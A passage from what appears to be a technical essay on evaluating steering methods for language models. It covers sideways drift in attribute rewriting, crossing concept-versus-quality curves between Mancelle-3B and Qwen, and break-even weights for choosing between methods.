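The model covered two thirds of the requested distance and went just as far sideways. This is typical of Chang and colleagues' results. With four attributes, the median orthogonality, which measures sideways movement, was 0.718 even for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model in its family. Going from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama 3.1 cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but larger models hardly reduced the sideways movement.

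These were rewriting prompts, but the method also applies to interventions on activations. The unsteered answer would be the starting point, and fluency and relevance would be two of the axes. The distances would still depend on how the researcher scales each axis, which implicitly weights the axes against each other.

### When the curves cross

Dominance can rank two methods only when their curves don't cross, and real curves can cross. When they do, someone has to decide how much quality to give up for a little more of the concept, which is a good argument for using a single score.

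In Castillo and colleagues' data, the curves for Mancelle-3B and Qwen with difference of means cross near a concept score of 0.74. Castillo and colleagues released Mancelle-3B in November 2026, having trained it from the start to take concepts through a channel separate from the text. At a concept score of about 0.6, its quality is 1.28, below Qwen's 1.47. At about 0.95, its quality is higher than Qwen's, at roughly 1.24 compared with roughly 0.9.

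Some of this crossing comes from the underlying models. Before steering, Qwen's quality is 1.77 and Mancelle's is 1.33. By a concept score of about 0.6, Qwen has lost 0.30 and Mancelle 0.05. If we plot losses instead of levels, Mancelle loses less quality from a concept score of about 0.35 upwards, and the crossing almost disappears. Levels are more useful for choosing a model, and losses for judging the steering method.

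Prompted Qwen is harder for Mancelle to beat. It scores 1.19 for the concept and 1.70 for quality, better than Mancelle on both at every strength except the highest. At that strength, Mancelle scores higher for the concept (1.31) but lower for quality (1.19), so neither method dominates, however the curves are drawn.

The more side effects are measured separately, the less often one method dominates another. If two methods' results were unrelated, one would dominate the other half the time on two measures, but only once in 2,048 times on twelve. Side effects tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than that in practice. Still, SteerScope could probably draw few conclusions about dominance if it hadn't first averaged its eleven side effects.

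Researchers can still avoid choosing the weights for everybody by reporting the weight at which the preferred method changes. Compared with prompted Qwen, Mancelle's top setting gains 0.12 on the concept and loses 0.51 in quality, so it is worth choosing only if a point of concept is worth more than about four points of quality. That threshold is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the concept gain runs from about 0 to 0.23. The threshold could be as low as about two, or there might be no concept gain at all.

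For the two prompts on Gemma-2-9B, the break-even weight is about 1.1. The fixed instruction is better for anyone willing to give up more than 1.1 points of relevance or fluency to gain one point of the concept. The hotel might accept that trade, but the cook would not.
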